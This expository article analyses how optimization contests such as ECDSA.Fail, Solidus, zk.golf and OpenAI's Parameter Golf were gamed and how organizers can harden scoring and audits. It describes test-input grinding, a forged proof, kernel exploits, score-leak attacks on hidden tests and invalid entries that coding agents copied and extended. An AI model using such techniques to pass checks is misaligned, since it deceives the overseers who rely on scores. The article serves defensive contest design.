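Each additional 0.01 percentage point of error makes the search about 2.5 times as long. Trying all 2⁴⁸ tails would cost about $20 million and could get an entry with an error rate of about 0.37% past the test. No amount of computing would get an entry with a 1% error rate past it, so the test still provides its intended guarantee.

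Accepting approximate circuits was reasonable because they are normal in this field, but the score should have included their error. A circuit that failed on 0.19% of inputs ranked exactly as if it never failed, although the entrant had to spend graphics-card time because of the errors.

Even entrants with an honest improvement had practically no chance of building on the current record unless they searched for a test set their circuit would pass. The participant replaced one part of a leading circuit with an exactly equivalent part and kept the old tail. The change produced a new hash and therefore a new test set, on which the circuit gave 16 wrong outputs and 9 phase errors, all from shortcuts it already contained.

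A lucky tail can also lower the score, because T is an average over the test inputs and some gates run only under certain conditions. Suppose the number of gates executed varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 2,000. The average over 9,024 inputs then varies by about 21 gates from one set to the next. An entrant who found ten clean tails, for under $40, could submit the luckiest and expect a measured average about 32 gates below the circuit's true average. The participant saw entrants take the lead by saving as few as 22 gates out of 1.3 million. A new tail was the main change in 19 of the 400 accepted changes that Long and colleagues classified.

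### How much of the improvement was real

To find out, Long and colleagues went back to 42 accepted entries, roughly every tenth one, and ran them all on the same 50,000 random inputs, which didn't depend on any circuit's hash. They divided each entry's score by its measured success rate, p̂:

```
Q × T / p̂
```

If an attempt succeeds with probability p̂, one success takes 1/p̂ attempts on average, so the adjusted score estimates the work per correct addition. The adjusted score fell nearly in proportion to the raw score because the success rates stayed close to 1.

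For the leading circuit, the adjustment raises the score from 1.496 billion to 1.499 billion. The improvement over the starting circuit falls from 86.09% to 86.06%, even assuming the starting circuit never failed. A circuit at the 1% limit would be only about 1% worse than its score. Uncounted errors of this size can't account for an 86% improvement, so Long and colleagues are right to treat most of it as real.

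They can account for a small improvement, though. Say an entrant removes 0.03% of the gates (about 390) and the error rate rises from 0.19% to 0.23%. The score improves by 0.03%, which would set a new record, but the circuit is slightly worse because the work per correct addition goes up by 0.01%. Finding a clean tail would cost about $80.

The comparison with Google's circuits needs a different correction, because the contest's task was easier. The leading score was about half of 2.99 billion, the product of the limits that Babbush and colleagues gave for their better circuit. But the contest supplies A as an ordinary number, whereas Google's circuits look A up in a table using quantum data. Long and colleagues added the lookup to the leading circuit, which took 11 more qubits and about 30% more gates. This raised the score to 1.96 billion, still about a third below Google's figure.

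Dividing by p̂ is also a lenient way to charge for errors. Nobody can notice halfway through a quantum computation that one addition has gone wrong and repeat it, and a full attack chains 28 additions. In October 2026, Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, proved a more cautious bound. If a circuit fails on a fraction ε of inputs, the probability of any later measurement result changes by at most

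```
2 · √ε
```

For an error rate of 0.192%, that allows a change of up to 8.8 percentage points, though the real effect may be far smaller. Even this bound holds only if the test draws inputs in the same proportions as the algorithm uses them. ECDSA.Fail tests random points on the curve, but early in a real attack the register can hold as few as 65,536 different points, and a circuit's error rate might be higher or lower on those.

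In *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) also tested what greater reliability requires. They fixed three circuits before drawing any test inputs, so nobody could tune a circuit to those inputs. All three circuits include the table lookup. One uses the older division method, and the other two use the newer two-bit method.

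| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Q × T, in billions | Failures in 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 1,162 | 1.523 million | 1.770 | 215 |
| Newer method | 1,338 | 1.128 million | 1.509 | 39 |
| Newer method, wider margins | 1,392 | 1.253 million | 1.744 | 0 |

The wider margins, which consist of more division steps and longer comparisons, raise the score by 15.6%. Dividing the score by p̂ would hardly change the ranking, because the version with 39 failures would have to fail on more than 13.5% of inputs before the safer one beat it. That ranking is sensible if a failure only means running the addition again, but wrong for a user who can't detect failures.

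### What a stricter test costs

The table compares ways of changing the rules by what they would do to the leading circuit, with its error rate of 0.192%.

| Remedy | Effect on the leading circuit | Main cost to the organizer |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 9,024 inputs after submission | Passes 1 time in 34 million | Keeping a secret and running every official test |
| Also limit entrants to 100 submissions | Passes at least once with a chance of 1 in 340,000 | Policing duplicate accounts, and slower progress |
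| Draw 102,400 inputs, still with no failures allowed | Practically never passes, even with a search | A few more minutes of computing per entry |
| Draw 100,000 fresh inputs and allow 200 failures | Passes about 3 times in 4 | Deciding how much error users can accept |
| Divide the score by the success probability | Score rises by 0.19% | Measuring error rates precisely enough to rank close entries |
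| Require a proof that the circuit is exact | Can't pass | A formal specification, and the loss of approximate designs |

Google's follow-up contest, on the competition site Kaggle, stops entrants from choosing their tests. Khattar and colleagues combine the circuit's hash with a secret number, called a salt, so an entrant can't predict which test inputs a new tail will produce. Once the organizers publish the salt, anyone can repeat the tests. Until then, entrants can test their circuits on their own inputs but can't reproduce the official result.

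If the rules still require zero failures, secret inputs make passing a matter of luck even for good circuits. A circuit with an error rate of 0.01%, about a twentieth of the leader's, would fail 59% of the time. Entrants would respond by resubmitting. A circuit with an error rate of 0.05% has a 10% chance of passing at least once in 10 submissions and a 67% chance in 100, so a contest with secret inputs also needs to limit attempts. But a tight limit takes away the quick feedback that let ECDSA.Fail's entrants build on one another's work.

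A limit on submissions would have done little under ECDSA.Fail's original rules, because entrants searched on their own machines. Banning the meaningless tail wouldn't have helped much either. Two neighboring gates that act on different qubits can usually go in either order, so 48 such pairs provide as many versions of a circuit as the tail did. The organizer could slow each draw with a hash that takes one second to compute. Trying 34 million tails would then take one processor core more than a year, but an entrant with 1,000 cores could finish overnight.

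Larger samples are cheap by comparison. Khattar and colleagues set the chance of being fooled at 2⁻¹²⁸. Solving (1 − ε)^N = 2⁻¹²⁸ shows that a clean pass on N inputs limits the error rate to about

```
88.7 / N
```

This gives a limit just under 1% for 10,240 inputs and just under 0.1% for 102,400. Their simulator tested a circuit of 86 million gates on 102,400 inputs in 150 seconds on one processor core. To keep the cautious bound of 2√ε within one percentage point, an organizer would need an error rate of at most 0.0025%. Testing for that takes about 3.5 million clean inputs, or around an hour and a half at that speed. The main burden falls on the entrants, who must use more qubits and gates to achieve reliability that users may not need.

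An error allowance avoids this. With 100,000 fresh inputs and up to 200 failures allowed, a circuit with an error rate of 0.1% would pass practically every time, and one with 0.25% would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts. But as with any cap, everyone would aim for an error rate just under 0.2%, because they would gain nothing by going lower.

Including the error rate in the score gives contestants a reason to keep reducing it. Khattar and colleagues do this for some of their tasks. They allow failures but count the repetitions an unreliable circuit would need, based on an upper limit for its error rate instead of the measured rate. At their confidence level, 192 failures in 100,000 inputs give an upper limit of about 0.43%, so the leading circuit would be scored as if its error rate were more than twice the measured 0.192%. Larger samples bring the limit closer to the measured rate.

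Using the measured rate is simpler, but it lets luck affect the score somewhat again. With 100,000 inputs per entry, an error rate near 0.19% is uncertain by about 0.03 percentage points either way. Two entries whose adjusted scores differ by less than about 0.04% are effectively tied, so the organizer should require a new record to beat the old one by more than that. With this margin, secret inputs and an adjusted score seem the best choice for a contest like ECDSA.Fail, because approximate circuits could still win and a lucky test set would help very little.

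Sometimes the organizer can test every possible input instead of a sample. One of the Kaggle tasks is to compute 1/√x for whole numbers x from 1 to 3,133,452, and the evaluator tries them all. It runs each input 64 times because the circuit measures some of its qubits along the way, which makes the results random, and a cleanup error might show up in only half the runs. That makes about 200 million runs, and all of them must succeed. Organizers should shrink a task to this size if it would still be useful. Point addition takes two 256-bit coordinates, so it has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

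A proof would cover every input, but it would be hard to get here. An approximate circuit isn't correct on every input, so its designer would have to prove a limit on the fraction of inputs that fail. An exact circuit would probably need many more gates. For the newer division method, Long and colleagues proved that the calculation always finishes within 197,376 steps, whereas the contest circuit allows 704. Another method has a proven limit of 741 steps, but Long and colleagues' unoptimized circuit for it takes 3,300 qubits and 7.5 million Toffoli gates, not counting the rest of the point addition.

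Their attempt to repair the newer circuit shows that even a large random sample can miss errors. They fixed several known faults, raised the number of steps to 768 and tested another 100,000 random inputs. None failed, which puts the error rate on random inputs below about 0.003% with 95% confidence. But dividing by 3 takes this method 1,135 steps, more than the circuit allows. The researchers built six valid pairs of points that lead to this division or to one of two other awkward ones, and ran each pair eight times. All 48 runs gave the wrong answer. A random sample would almost never include those points, but a proof of correctness would have to cover them.

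## Protecting the scorer and the hidden tests

Google's zero-knowledge proofs showed that a checking program had run on each secret circuit, passed the circuit on all 9,024 tests and found its gate and qubit counts within stated limits. In April 2026, about two weeks after Google published the proofs, the security firm Trail of Bits published one with better figures, and Google's verification software accepted it. The firm's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the new figures were false.

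| | Google's low-gate circuit | Google's low-qubit circuit | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates reported | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

The forged circuit actually used 5,980,691 Toffoli gates. Under ECDSA.Fail's formula, which multiplies qubits by Toffoli gates, it would have scored 0, a score nobody could have beaten.

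The zero-knowledge proof did establish that Google's program had run and produced these figures. The flaws were in the program, which didn't check that the file describing the circuit was well formed and contained only permitted types of operation. It also didn't check that each operation was possible on a quantum computer, and the forged circuit couldn't have run on one. Trail of Bits presumes that Google left out some of these checks for speed, because proving that a program ran takes much more computation than running it.

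Google patched the program, and the company's scientific claims stood. Any expert would have been suspicious of a Toffoli count of 0, because point addition needs multiplications, which a quantum circuit can't do without Toffoli gates or something similarly resource-intensive. But Trail of Bits could have forged any count, and 2 million would have looked like a respectable improvement.

An organizer should treat every entry as hostile input and reject anything the scorer doesn't recognize. Checking each entry once, before the tests begin, avoids repeating the checks in every test.

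### Files that entrants can't change

The Solidus compiler contest has a harder version of this problem because entrants submit a modified copy of the whole project, including the correctness theorem, the definitions it relies on and the scripts that check the entry. Paradigm therefore freezes some of the files.

| Frozen | What an entrant could do if it weren't |
|---|---|
| Correctness theorems and the compiler's entry point | Prove something easier, or prove it about a compiler that the scorer never runs |
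| Definitions of how programs behave | Define any two programs as equivalent |
| The version of Lean and the library that models Ethereum's virtual machine | Choose a version with a known bug |
| Checking scripts and scoring code | Skip a check or print a lower total |

Paradigm checks these files by hash, so changing a single character disqualifies an entry. A public check runs first, and then a private machine repeats it with settings that entrants can't change. The repetition matters because the public check consists of files in the project, and an entrant might disable it by editing them.

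The private machine also rebuilds the proof, in a sandbox with no internet connection. Building a Lean project can run code the entrant wrote, and this machine holds the hidden tests. Without a connection, that code can't send the tests to the entrant over the internet.

Pinning the versions of Lean and its libraries also keeps the theorem's meaning fixed, since the same text can mean something different after a library changes a definition. Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, a public benchmark for Lean proofs, supports two versions of Lean, each with its own pinned libraries. Its automatic checks confirm that every problem statement compiles under both versions, but not that it means the same thing in both. A contest that pins a single version avoids this uncertainty. The organizer still has to be ready to update that version. Anyone who had pinned Lean on 21 July 2026 would have needed two security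 updates within a week.

The last part of the proof check is a list of permitted axioms. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so an entrant could simply declare "this compiler is correct" as one. Paradigm requires the correctness theorems to depend on exactly three standard axioms. This excludes assumptions the entrant invented and proofs with gaps, because Lean records each gap as an axiom. It also excludes results that Lean got by running compiled code without the kernel checking the calculation.

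### What comparator adds

The axiom list is only as reliable as the program that prints it. In *FRO's new verifier*, a discussion of Lean's planned checker, Rute (2025) listed known tricks, including switching off the kernel's check and exploiting a bug in the axiom command itself. The checker's developer, Henrik Böving, replied that the tool, which became comparator, would trust the organizer's challenge file and assume the entrant's file to be "arbitrarily evil".

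Comparator builds the entrant's file in a sandbox, where a separate program converts the finished proof into plain data. Outside the sandbox, comparator uses only this data to make its comparisons and run the kernel. None of the entrant's code is running by then, so it can't interfere with the verdict. Reservoir warns organizers not to compile an entry on the same machine beforehand, because the entry could then alter the challenge file. The simplest precaution is to use a fresh copy of the machine for each entry.

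Paradigm's published rules require a successful build and a clean axiom list but don't mention comparator. They therefore rely more on the sandbox and the frozen files than the rules of zk.golf and better.codes, which both use comparator.

Researchers found two serious bugs in Lean's kernel in July 2026, and comparator's design protected against one of them. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that it let malicious code get any theorem accepted, but only if the code ran in the same process as the kernel, which comparator prevents.

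Comparator did not stop the second. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

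A second kernel, nanoda, didn't have this bug. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Kumar also showed how to combine the bug with an unrelated one in nanoda, so that both kernels accepted the same false proof. Lean now ships with five kernels, according to the Lean Language Reference. An attacker needs a bug in every kernel that comparator uses, so using several makes an attack much harder, though not impossible.

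The organizer should also keep all accepted entries and recheck them after each kernel fix. Böving timed one check at 20 seconds on a single processor core. At that speed, checking 400 entries would take a little over two hours.

### Proving the score as well as the entry

All of this protects the proof that an entry is correct. In Solidus an ordinary program still computes the score, as in Google's case, and a bug in it could produce another false record. zk.golf avoids this by making the score a theorem. For the two-constraint circuit for y = x³ + x + 5, an entrant would have to prove five statements, which look roughly like this:

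```
sound(cubic)
complete(cubic)
isR1CS(cubic)
allocations(cubic) = 2
constraints(cubic) = 2
```

The same circuit appears in all five, so the count can't leave out a constraint that the soundness proof relies on. This circuit has two constraints, and an entrant on zk.golf who wanted to report only one would have to prove that 2 = 1. In the forged Google proof, by contrast, the program executed operations that it never counted.

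A cost proof depends on how the organizer defined the cost. Suppose a careless definition counted a nested circuit as one constraint, whatever it contained. An entrant could put the whole design inside a single inner circuit and prove a count of 1. The kernel would accept the proof because it is valid under that definition. Before opening the contest, the organizer should count the constraints in a few small circuits by hand, including nested ones, and compare the results with the counts the formal definition gives.

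better.codes goes a step further, because its score is the security bound that the entrant proves. The contest concerns koalaIRS12, a problem about the error-correcting codes inside many modern proof systems. Designers of those systems aim for 128 bits of security, but the Ethereum Foundation explains that the guarantee holds in full only if certain unproved conjectures are true. An entrant who proves 60 bits has shown that a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1 in 2⁶⁰, and each further bit halves that limit. The organizers fix the theorem's form, the parameters and the checking software, and entrants may write only in a designated part of the project.

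Machine-checking the proof rules out an exaggerated score, unless the checker has a bug or the formal statement is wrong. The score can still be too low, since the true figure could be 100 bits or more even if an entrant has proved only 60. The score also covers only one problem at one choice of parameters, so it can't reveal mistakes elsewhere in a proof system or in its implementation. No one knows whether 128 bits is provable for koalaIRS12. The organizers publish entrants' impossibility results as well as their proofs, which should save others from dead ends.

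The approach suits contests whose goal is a mathematical quantity. Solidus's goal is to save gas on the contracts people use, and which contracts those are cannot be determined by mathematical proof.

### How scores give away hidden tests

Solidus's private test suite measures gas and also checks for failures that the theorem doesn't rule out. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* explains that the theorem guarantees only soundness, meaning that any code the compiler produces is correct, and that a holdout test suite checks completeness and performance "heuristically". A compiler that refused every contract would satisfy the theorem. An entrant could also drop support for a feature that gets in the way of an optimization, and only a test contract that used the feature would expose this. The suite therefore has to cover the whole language, including its rarely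 used parts.

If the suite were public, an entrant could write a compiler that recognized each test contract and output hand-tuned code for it. That code might be correct, so the theorem could still hold, but other contracts would not benefit. Paradigm therefore keeps the suite private, publishes only total gas, limits each account to three scoring runs a day, and accepts a new record only if it improves on the old one by at least 0.1%.

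A private suite doesn't stay entirely private, because every score depends on it. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how to exploit this in machine-learning contests without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose a hidden test has 4,000 yes-or-no answers:

1. The entrant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Each set gets about 2,000 answers right, give or take 32.
2. The entrant keeps the 500 or so sets that scored above 2,000. On average, these have about 25 more correct answers than chance would give, so each guess in them is right 50.6% of the time.
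3. For each question, the entrant submits the majority answer among those 500 sets. The majority is right about 61% of the time.

The leaderboard now shows 61%, but the entrant would score 50% on new questions. This gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions.

A Solidus entrant could learn far more from each run, because the entry is a program that reads the private contracts. The theorem doesn't cover gas, so a compiler can waste it on purpose. Suppose an entrant modifies the record compiler to waste 1,000 gas when deploying any contract that uses feature A, 100,000 for feature B and 10 million for feature C:

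```
New total          81,986,473
Record total       60,779,473
Difference         21,207,000  =  2 · 10,000,000 + 12 · 100,000 + 7 · 1,000
```

If fewer than 100 contracts use each feature, the digits show that two contracts use C, twelve use B and seven use A. Publishing only the total doesn't prevent this, because the entrant can assign different digits to different questions. An eight-digit total can carry about 26 bits, enough to answer 26 yes-or-no questions, so three runs a day could reveal almost 80 answers daily.

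Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise shows the old best again. An author would then learn nothing from submitting a wasteful compiler, since it would never beat the record. Exact totals from 300 runs could carry about 7,900 bits. Suppose that under the Ladder ten of those runs set records, and the organizer rounds each record to one of 1,000 possible values. The published scores would then carry about 160 bits, with about 60 from which runs set records and about 100 from the ten rounded values.

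In Blum and Hardt's theoretical results, when the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, the error that an attacker can cause under ordinary scoring grows about tenfold, while the main term in the Ladder's guaranteed limit on error grows by about 26%. The Ladder also costs honest entrants little in the rankings. When Blum and Hardt used it to rescore a real contest with 1,785 scored submissions, the top ten barely changed.

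Solidus requires a new record to beat the old one by a minimum margin, but its private machine reports a total for every scored entry. Reporting totals only for records would be safer, though an entrant whose idea saved 0.09% would no longer find out how close it came to a record. That loss seems acceptable, since entrants can measure their progress on a public set of contracts.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that defeats the Ladder when the hidden test is small, and proposes releasing a score computed from a random resample of that test. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder holds up well against many submissions but may be vulnerable to an entrant with many accounts. Run limits are also vulnerable to multiple accounts. At three runs a day, the 1,000 random submissions above would take one account 334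 days, but 20 accounts only 17. Additional accounts help much less if the contest has a single Ladder for everyone, as a shared record does, because each new score has to beat the overall best.

The 0.1% minimum does little to limit the number of records. Entrants could have divided Solidus's fall from 90.7 to 60.8 million gas into about 400 records of the minimum size, though they set 13. The minimum is mainly useful for stopping a tweak that saves a few hundred gas on one test contract from taking the record.

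### What to keep secret

Contests that score only a theorem, such as zk.golf and better.codes, don't need hidden tests. Everyone can read the complete rules and recompute any score.

Hidden tests require outsiders to take more on trust. Nobody without access to Paradigm's suite can confirm that the current record uses 60,779,473 gas, or judge whether the test contracts resemble the ones people deploy. A bug in the private machine's software could also last longer if few people can examine it. Trail of Bits writes that Google's decision to release its simulator and instructions was "the sole reason" it could find the flaws. The forged proof was embarrassing, but without the public code, the flaws might have remained until someone malicious exploited them.

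This is a strong argument for publishing the scoring code, but the test inputs can stay secret. In SAIR's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, entrants write a program that decides whether one algebraic law implies another and backs each answer with a Lean proof. They can run the official judge on their own computers with 1,669 practice problems, and only the final problems are secret. The judge generates the theorem statement itself, so publishing its code doesn't let entrants substitute an easier one.

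Hidden tests also become less reliable with reuse. The four contests based on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, all used the same 100 private tasks between 2020 and 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that the organizers disclosed about 10,000 scores on them over that period. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on the last of these contests, recommended one hidden set for scores during the contest and another for the final ranking. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes that arrangement, with 120 tasks in each set. Entrants can still tune to the first set, but this helps them in the final ranking only if the improvement carries over to the second.

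A suite has to stay secret only while the contest is running. On the opening day, the organizer can hash the suite together with a long random number and publish the hash. The random number prevents anyone from testing guesses against the hash. When the season closes, the organizer publishes the suite and the number. Anyone can then confirm that the tests never changed and recompute the totals, including the per-contract results that the organizer withheld during the season. This scheme requires a new suite for each season. It would be straightforward for Solidus because Paradigm already archives the exact code behind every record.

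## Running the contest and checking whether the gains are real

Parameter Golf, OpenAI's language-model contest, had no proof checker to reject bad entries, so people had to do it. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100 graphics processors to train a model, which had to fit into 16 MB together with its training code. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, over 1,000 people submitted more than 2,000 entries in eight weeks, at times hundreds in a day. The vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents.

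Many entries were small changes to the current leaders, which spread both good and bad ideas quickly. When an entry that broke the guidelines got an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes copied it and kept developing the same invalid approach. The organizers couldn't read every entry and still keep the leaderboard up to date, so they built a triage bot on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to flag entries for human review. They also reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard themselves.

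Suppose 300 entries arrive in a day, 30 of them invalid, and a bot flags 90% of the invalid ones and 10% of the valid ones. Reviewers then have 54 entries to read instead of 300, and three invalid ones get through. Invalid entries in the middle of the ranking do little harm, but contestants will soon copy one at the top, so a person should read every entry that would set a record, whether or not the bot flags it.

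Slow reviews have a similar effect. In the entrant's diary *Return to the Competition*, Maio complains that by 27 March 2026 the official leaderboard was eight days out of date. Entrants instead followed the open pull requests, which were public submissions showing whatever scores their authors claimed. On that day, the list in OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026) included a claim of 0.00000035 bits per byte. The test text is about 151 million bytes long, so the model would have needed only 53 bits of further information to reproduce all of it. An automatic check for impossible scores would have caught this claim.

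### How entries broke the rules

The score in Parameter Golf depends on the probability a model gives to the text that comes next. The score measures prediction only if the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1. If four words are equally likely to come next, an accurate model gives each a probability of 0.25 and scores 2 bits, where lower is better. A program that gives each of them 0.9 scores only 0.15 bits whichever word appears, although it has predicted nothing.

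Some of the most striking entries had this fault. RoyiRa (2026), in *Record*, combined an ordinary model with a cache of phrases from the text it had already scored. An organizer rejected the entry because the cache's probabilities weren't properly normalized and the program used the next token to decide how to mix them. aamodbhatt (2026), in *Record*, went over part of the test text twice, so the second pass tested the program on text it had already learned from. haikosys, in *Record*, took the cache idea further, using a tiny model only to supply estimates to the cache. The entry reported 0.0804 bits per byte, but it was a degenerate solution in a contest about training better small models.

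A less obvious version affected a group of entries that mixed a model's predictions with those of a classical text-compression method, one byte at a time. *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, by leon2k2k2k, showed that in these entries, including leon2k2k2k's own, the probabilities of the possible next bytes could add up to more than 1. The entries spread each token's uncertainty evenly over its bytes. Suppose two two-byte tokens both start with "a" and have probability 0.25 each, and a one-byte token "b" has probability 0.5. Each byte of the longer tokens gets the square root of 0.25, or 0.5. The probability that the first byte is "a" is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the probability that it is "b" is 0.5, for a total of 1.5. With valid probabilities, adding the compression method made the score worse.

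Training during the test was legal if the program scored each piece of text before learning from it. Maio's entry tuned a few parameters on the same tokens that it then scored. When Maio restricted the tuning to text already scored, the result was 1.1775, against 1.1602 with no tuning at all. (Maio describes this as keeping about 5% of the gain, but lower is better, so the printed figures show a small loss.)

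The organizer's final audit, *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows* (cocohearts, 2026), nearly missed a more ordinary mistake. One entry's training data contained 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents, because its author had apparently run a data-preparation script with the wrong default setting. leon2k2k2k noticed that the entry's log listed 1,499 training files, while clean runs listed 80. cocohearts had excluded another entry for the same overlap but missed this one, despite using several Codex graders.

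| What the entry did | Score with it | Score without it | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a phrase cache with invalid probabilities (RoyiRa) | 0.1003 | 1.1271 | Rejected |
| Scored some of the text twice (aamodbhatt) | 0.1181 | 1.1595 | Rejected |
| Tuned parameters on the tokens it then scored (Maio) | 0.7406 | 1.1602 | Undecided when Maio wrote in April |
| Spread uncertainty evenly over bytes (leon2k2k2k) | 1.0324 | 1.0834 | Unresolved in early May |
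| Trained on most of the test documents (cocohearts) | 1.0567 | Not reported | Excluded |

Rerunning these programs would have reproduced their scores without exposing any of their faults. People found the faults by reading code and logs. The entry that was trained on test documents was the hardest to suspect, because its score was within 0.0002 of the eventual winner's.

A better scorer could have prevented most of the others. It could hide the test text, require the program to give a probability for every possible next token, check that the probabilities add up to 1, and only then reveal the token. A program couldn't look ahead or go over the text again to improve its score. This scorer would run more slowly, and it wouldn't detect test documents in the training data.

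### Disputes about deadlines and luck

cocohearts' audit covered 192 entries from the last days of the contest. One of them, number 2135, had arrived eleven minutes before the deadline with complete code but no results. cocohearts excluded it, then admitted it after objections, under a grace policy for entries whose code was public in time. It became the final record, at 1.05651.

Another entrant, andrewbaggio1, pointed out that the author, codemath3000, had filed six variants just before the deadline and closed the other five once the results were in. codemath3000 replied that the variants were a small set of combinations of known settings, and that there had been no time to test them first. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the advantage. In the thread of an earlier update, *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard* (cocohearts, 2026), codemath3000 gave the standard deviation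 between runs of a similar entry as 0.0009. The average of three such runs has a standard error of about 0.0005, so the best of six equally good variants would look about 0.0007 better than it really was. Three of the last entries claimed 1.05651, 1.05670 and 1.05702, so that much luck could have changed their order.

The leniency also disadvantaged people who had obeyed the deadline, such as andrewbaggio1, who had stopped an unfinished run when time ran out. Entrants in the earlier thread raised a related complaint about an entry that kept its place in the queue after its score changed. An organizer can avoid both problems by dating each entry from when its final files and results are complete, and by asking each entrant to nominate one entry at the deadline.

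Luck with hardware also affected results. Maio rented the same model of graphics processor in several regions and found that a training step took 216 milliseconds in Japan and 91 in India. The faster machines could train on 2.4 times as much data in ten minutes. Where speed affects the score, the organizer should run every record on the same machine, or limit training steps instead of training time.

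### Auditing a leaderboard

An audit checks whether better scores were real improvements, which enforcing the rules can't establish on its own. Auditors re-score a sample of entries on fresh inputs, measure the intended cost directly, read the code to classify the changes, and test the winner in its real setting. ECDSA.Fail, the quantum-circuit contest, has had the most thorough audit of this kind.

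The 42 entries that Long and colleagues re-scored were enough to judge the overall trend, but a sample of that size can easily miss a few bad entries. If five of 400 entries were worthless, a random sample of 42 would miss all five 57% of the time. The auditor should also re-score the winner, every entry that made an unusually large jump, and a few entries just before and after each jump.

The auditor should fix the procedure before seeing the new inputs, because an auditor can overfit to the audit's inputs just as an entrant can overfit to the contest's. In their later study of three circuits, Long and colleagues froze the circuits, the test program, and the analysis scripts before drawing any inputs. They had tuned one circuit's settings on a separate set of inputs. They also labeled an older comparison exploratory because its inputs had already influenced the design.

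The intended cost is easy to measure in some contests. An organizer can time a prover on every tenth record from a constraint-counting contest, or check a compiler by compiling contracts from outside the test suite. But nobody can time ECDSA.Fail's circuits, because no quantum computer can run them. The closest substitute is to estimate the resources the full algorithm would need, as in the tests of its real setting below.

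#### What 400 changes did

To see where the improvement came from, Long and colleagues classified 400 accepted changes by reading the differences in the source code. Titles and setting names were often misleading. They put each change into one category, even if it did several things.

| Main effect of the change | Number |
|---|---|
| Removed redundant work | 244 |
| Freed or reused qubits sooner | 50 |
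| Cleared temporary values by measuring them | 22 |
| Used values known in advance to skip work | 19 |
| Replaced, merged or regrouped operations | 34 |
| Stored the record of the division more compactly | 7 |
| Switched to a different algorithm | 2 |
| Only searched for favorable test inputs | 19 |
| Made no material difference | 3 |

Only 19 changes (4.8%) were purely a search for better test inputs, but about half of the audited changes included both such a search and a real edit. To separate the two, the researchers ignored the meaningless operations at the end of each circuit, compared the rest, and counted the gates in the circuit instead of the average number that ran during the test. If two circuits are identical apart from those meaningless operations, the entire gain came from the choice of inputs.

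The largest category mixes exact savings with approximations. Of its 244 changes, 149 narrowed a comparison or calculation to fewer bits, 37 adjusted thresholds or the number of repetitions, 37 cut short the handling of carries, and 21 deleted gates with no effect. Some of the narrower calculations are provably exact, but others were safe only on the inputs the contest happened to test, so "redundant" includes work that a few inputs do need. Separate categories for exact savings and approximations would be more useful in another contest.

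The counts also don't measure how much each kind of change contributed. Long and colleagues found that a few structural changes produced disproportionately large improvements, while many of the common changes produced small ones. To find a category's share, an auditor can add up the logarithms of the score ratios for the changes in that category. Adding percentages would give the wrong total, since two successive 50% cuts make a 75% cut, not a 100% cut.

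The public record also leaves out the experiments that people and agents tried privately and abandoned. By the July cutoff it contained 826 submissions, of which 412 were accepted, 253 were rejected and 161 failed to run. Nobody can tell from it how often an agent's ideas succeeded, or whether the same people would have done as well without agents.

#### The missing lookup

ECDSA.Fail's task differs from the best version of the algorithm it is meant to improve. To attack a Bitcoin key, Shor's algorithm has to multiply two curve points by 256-bit numbers. Processing those numbers one bit at a time takes 512 additions, each with a point fixed in advance, much like the contest's task. The faster method processes 16 bits at a time and needs 28 additions, but the point to add then depends on qubits in superposition, so the circuit has to look it up in a table of 65,536 points.

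The contest supplied that point as ordinary numbers, and entrants took advantage of this. For example, the winning circuit uses three times the point's x-coordinate, which an ordinary computer can calculate in advance. Adding the lookup raised that circuit's Toffoli count by about 29.6%, from 1,299,453 to 1,684,161.

Part of that increase was avoidable. In their later paper, Long and colleagues found a way to clear the looked-up values with fewer Toffoli gates, which reduced the total to 1,523,120, about 17% above the contest figure. Entrants had no reason to look for this improvement during the contest, because the scored task had no lookup. An increase found in an audit can therefore look unavoidable just because nobody has yet tried to reduce it.

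The lookup also uses many gates that the score doesn't count. The first version with a lookup had about 23 times as many total operations as the original circuit. Leaving the additional operations out of the score may be badly wrong for some hardware.

The later two-bit division method beat the July winner in all three comparisons. It scored 15.9% better on the contest's task, 11.9% better with the original lookup added to both circuits, and 14.8% better with the more efficient cleanup. For an organizer who mainly wants to know which design is better, this consistent ranking matters more than the 29.6% increase.

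#### Chaining 28 additions

Small error rates matter more when an algorithm repeats the circuit. Long and colleagues estimated the work for a whole attack from each circuit's qubits Q, Toffoli gates T and error rate ε, with a standard allowance for the lookup:

```
28 · (Q + 16) · (T + 196,608) / (1 − 28ε)
```

The denominator is a cautious estimate of the chance that all 28 additions succeed. If errors are ignored, the formula gives 318 billion for the contest's starting circuit and 48.9 billion for the July winner, an improvement of 84.6%. Including the winner's error rate of 0.192% raises its figure to 51.7 billion and reduces the improvement to 83.7%.

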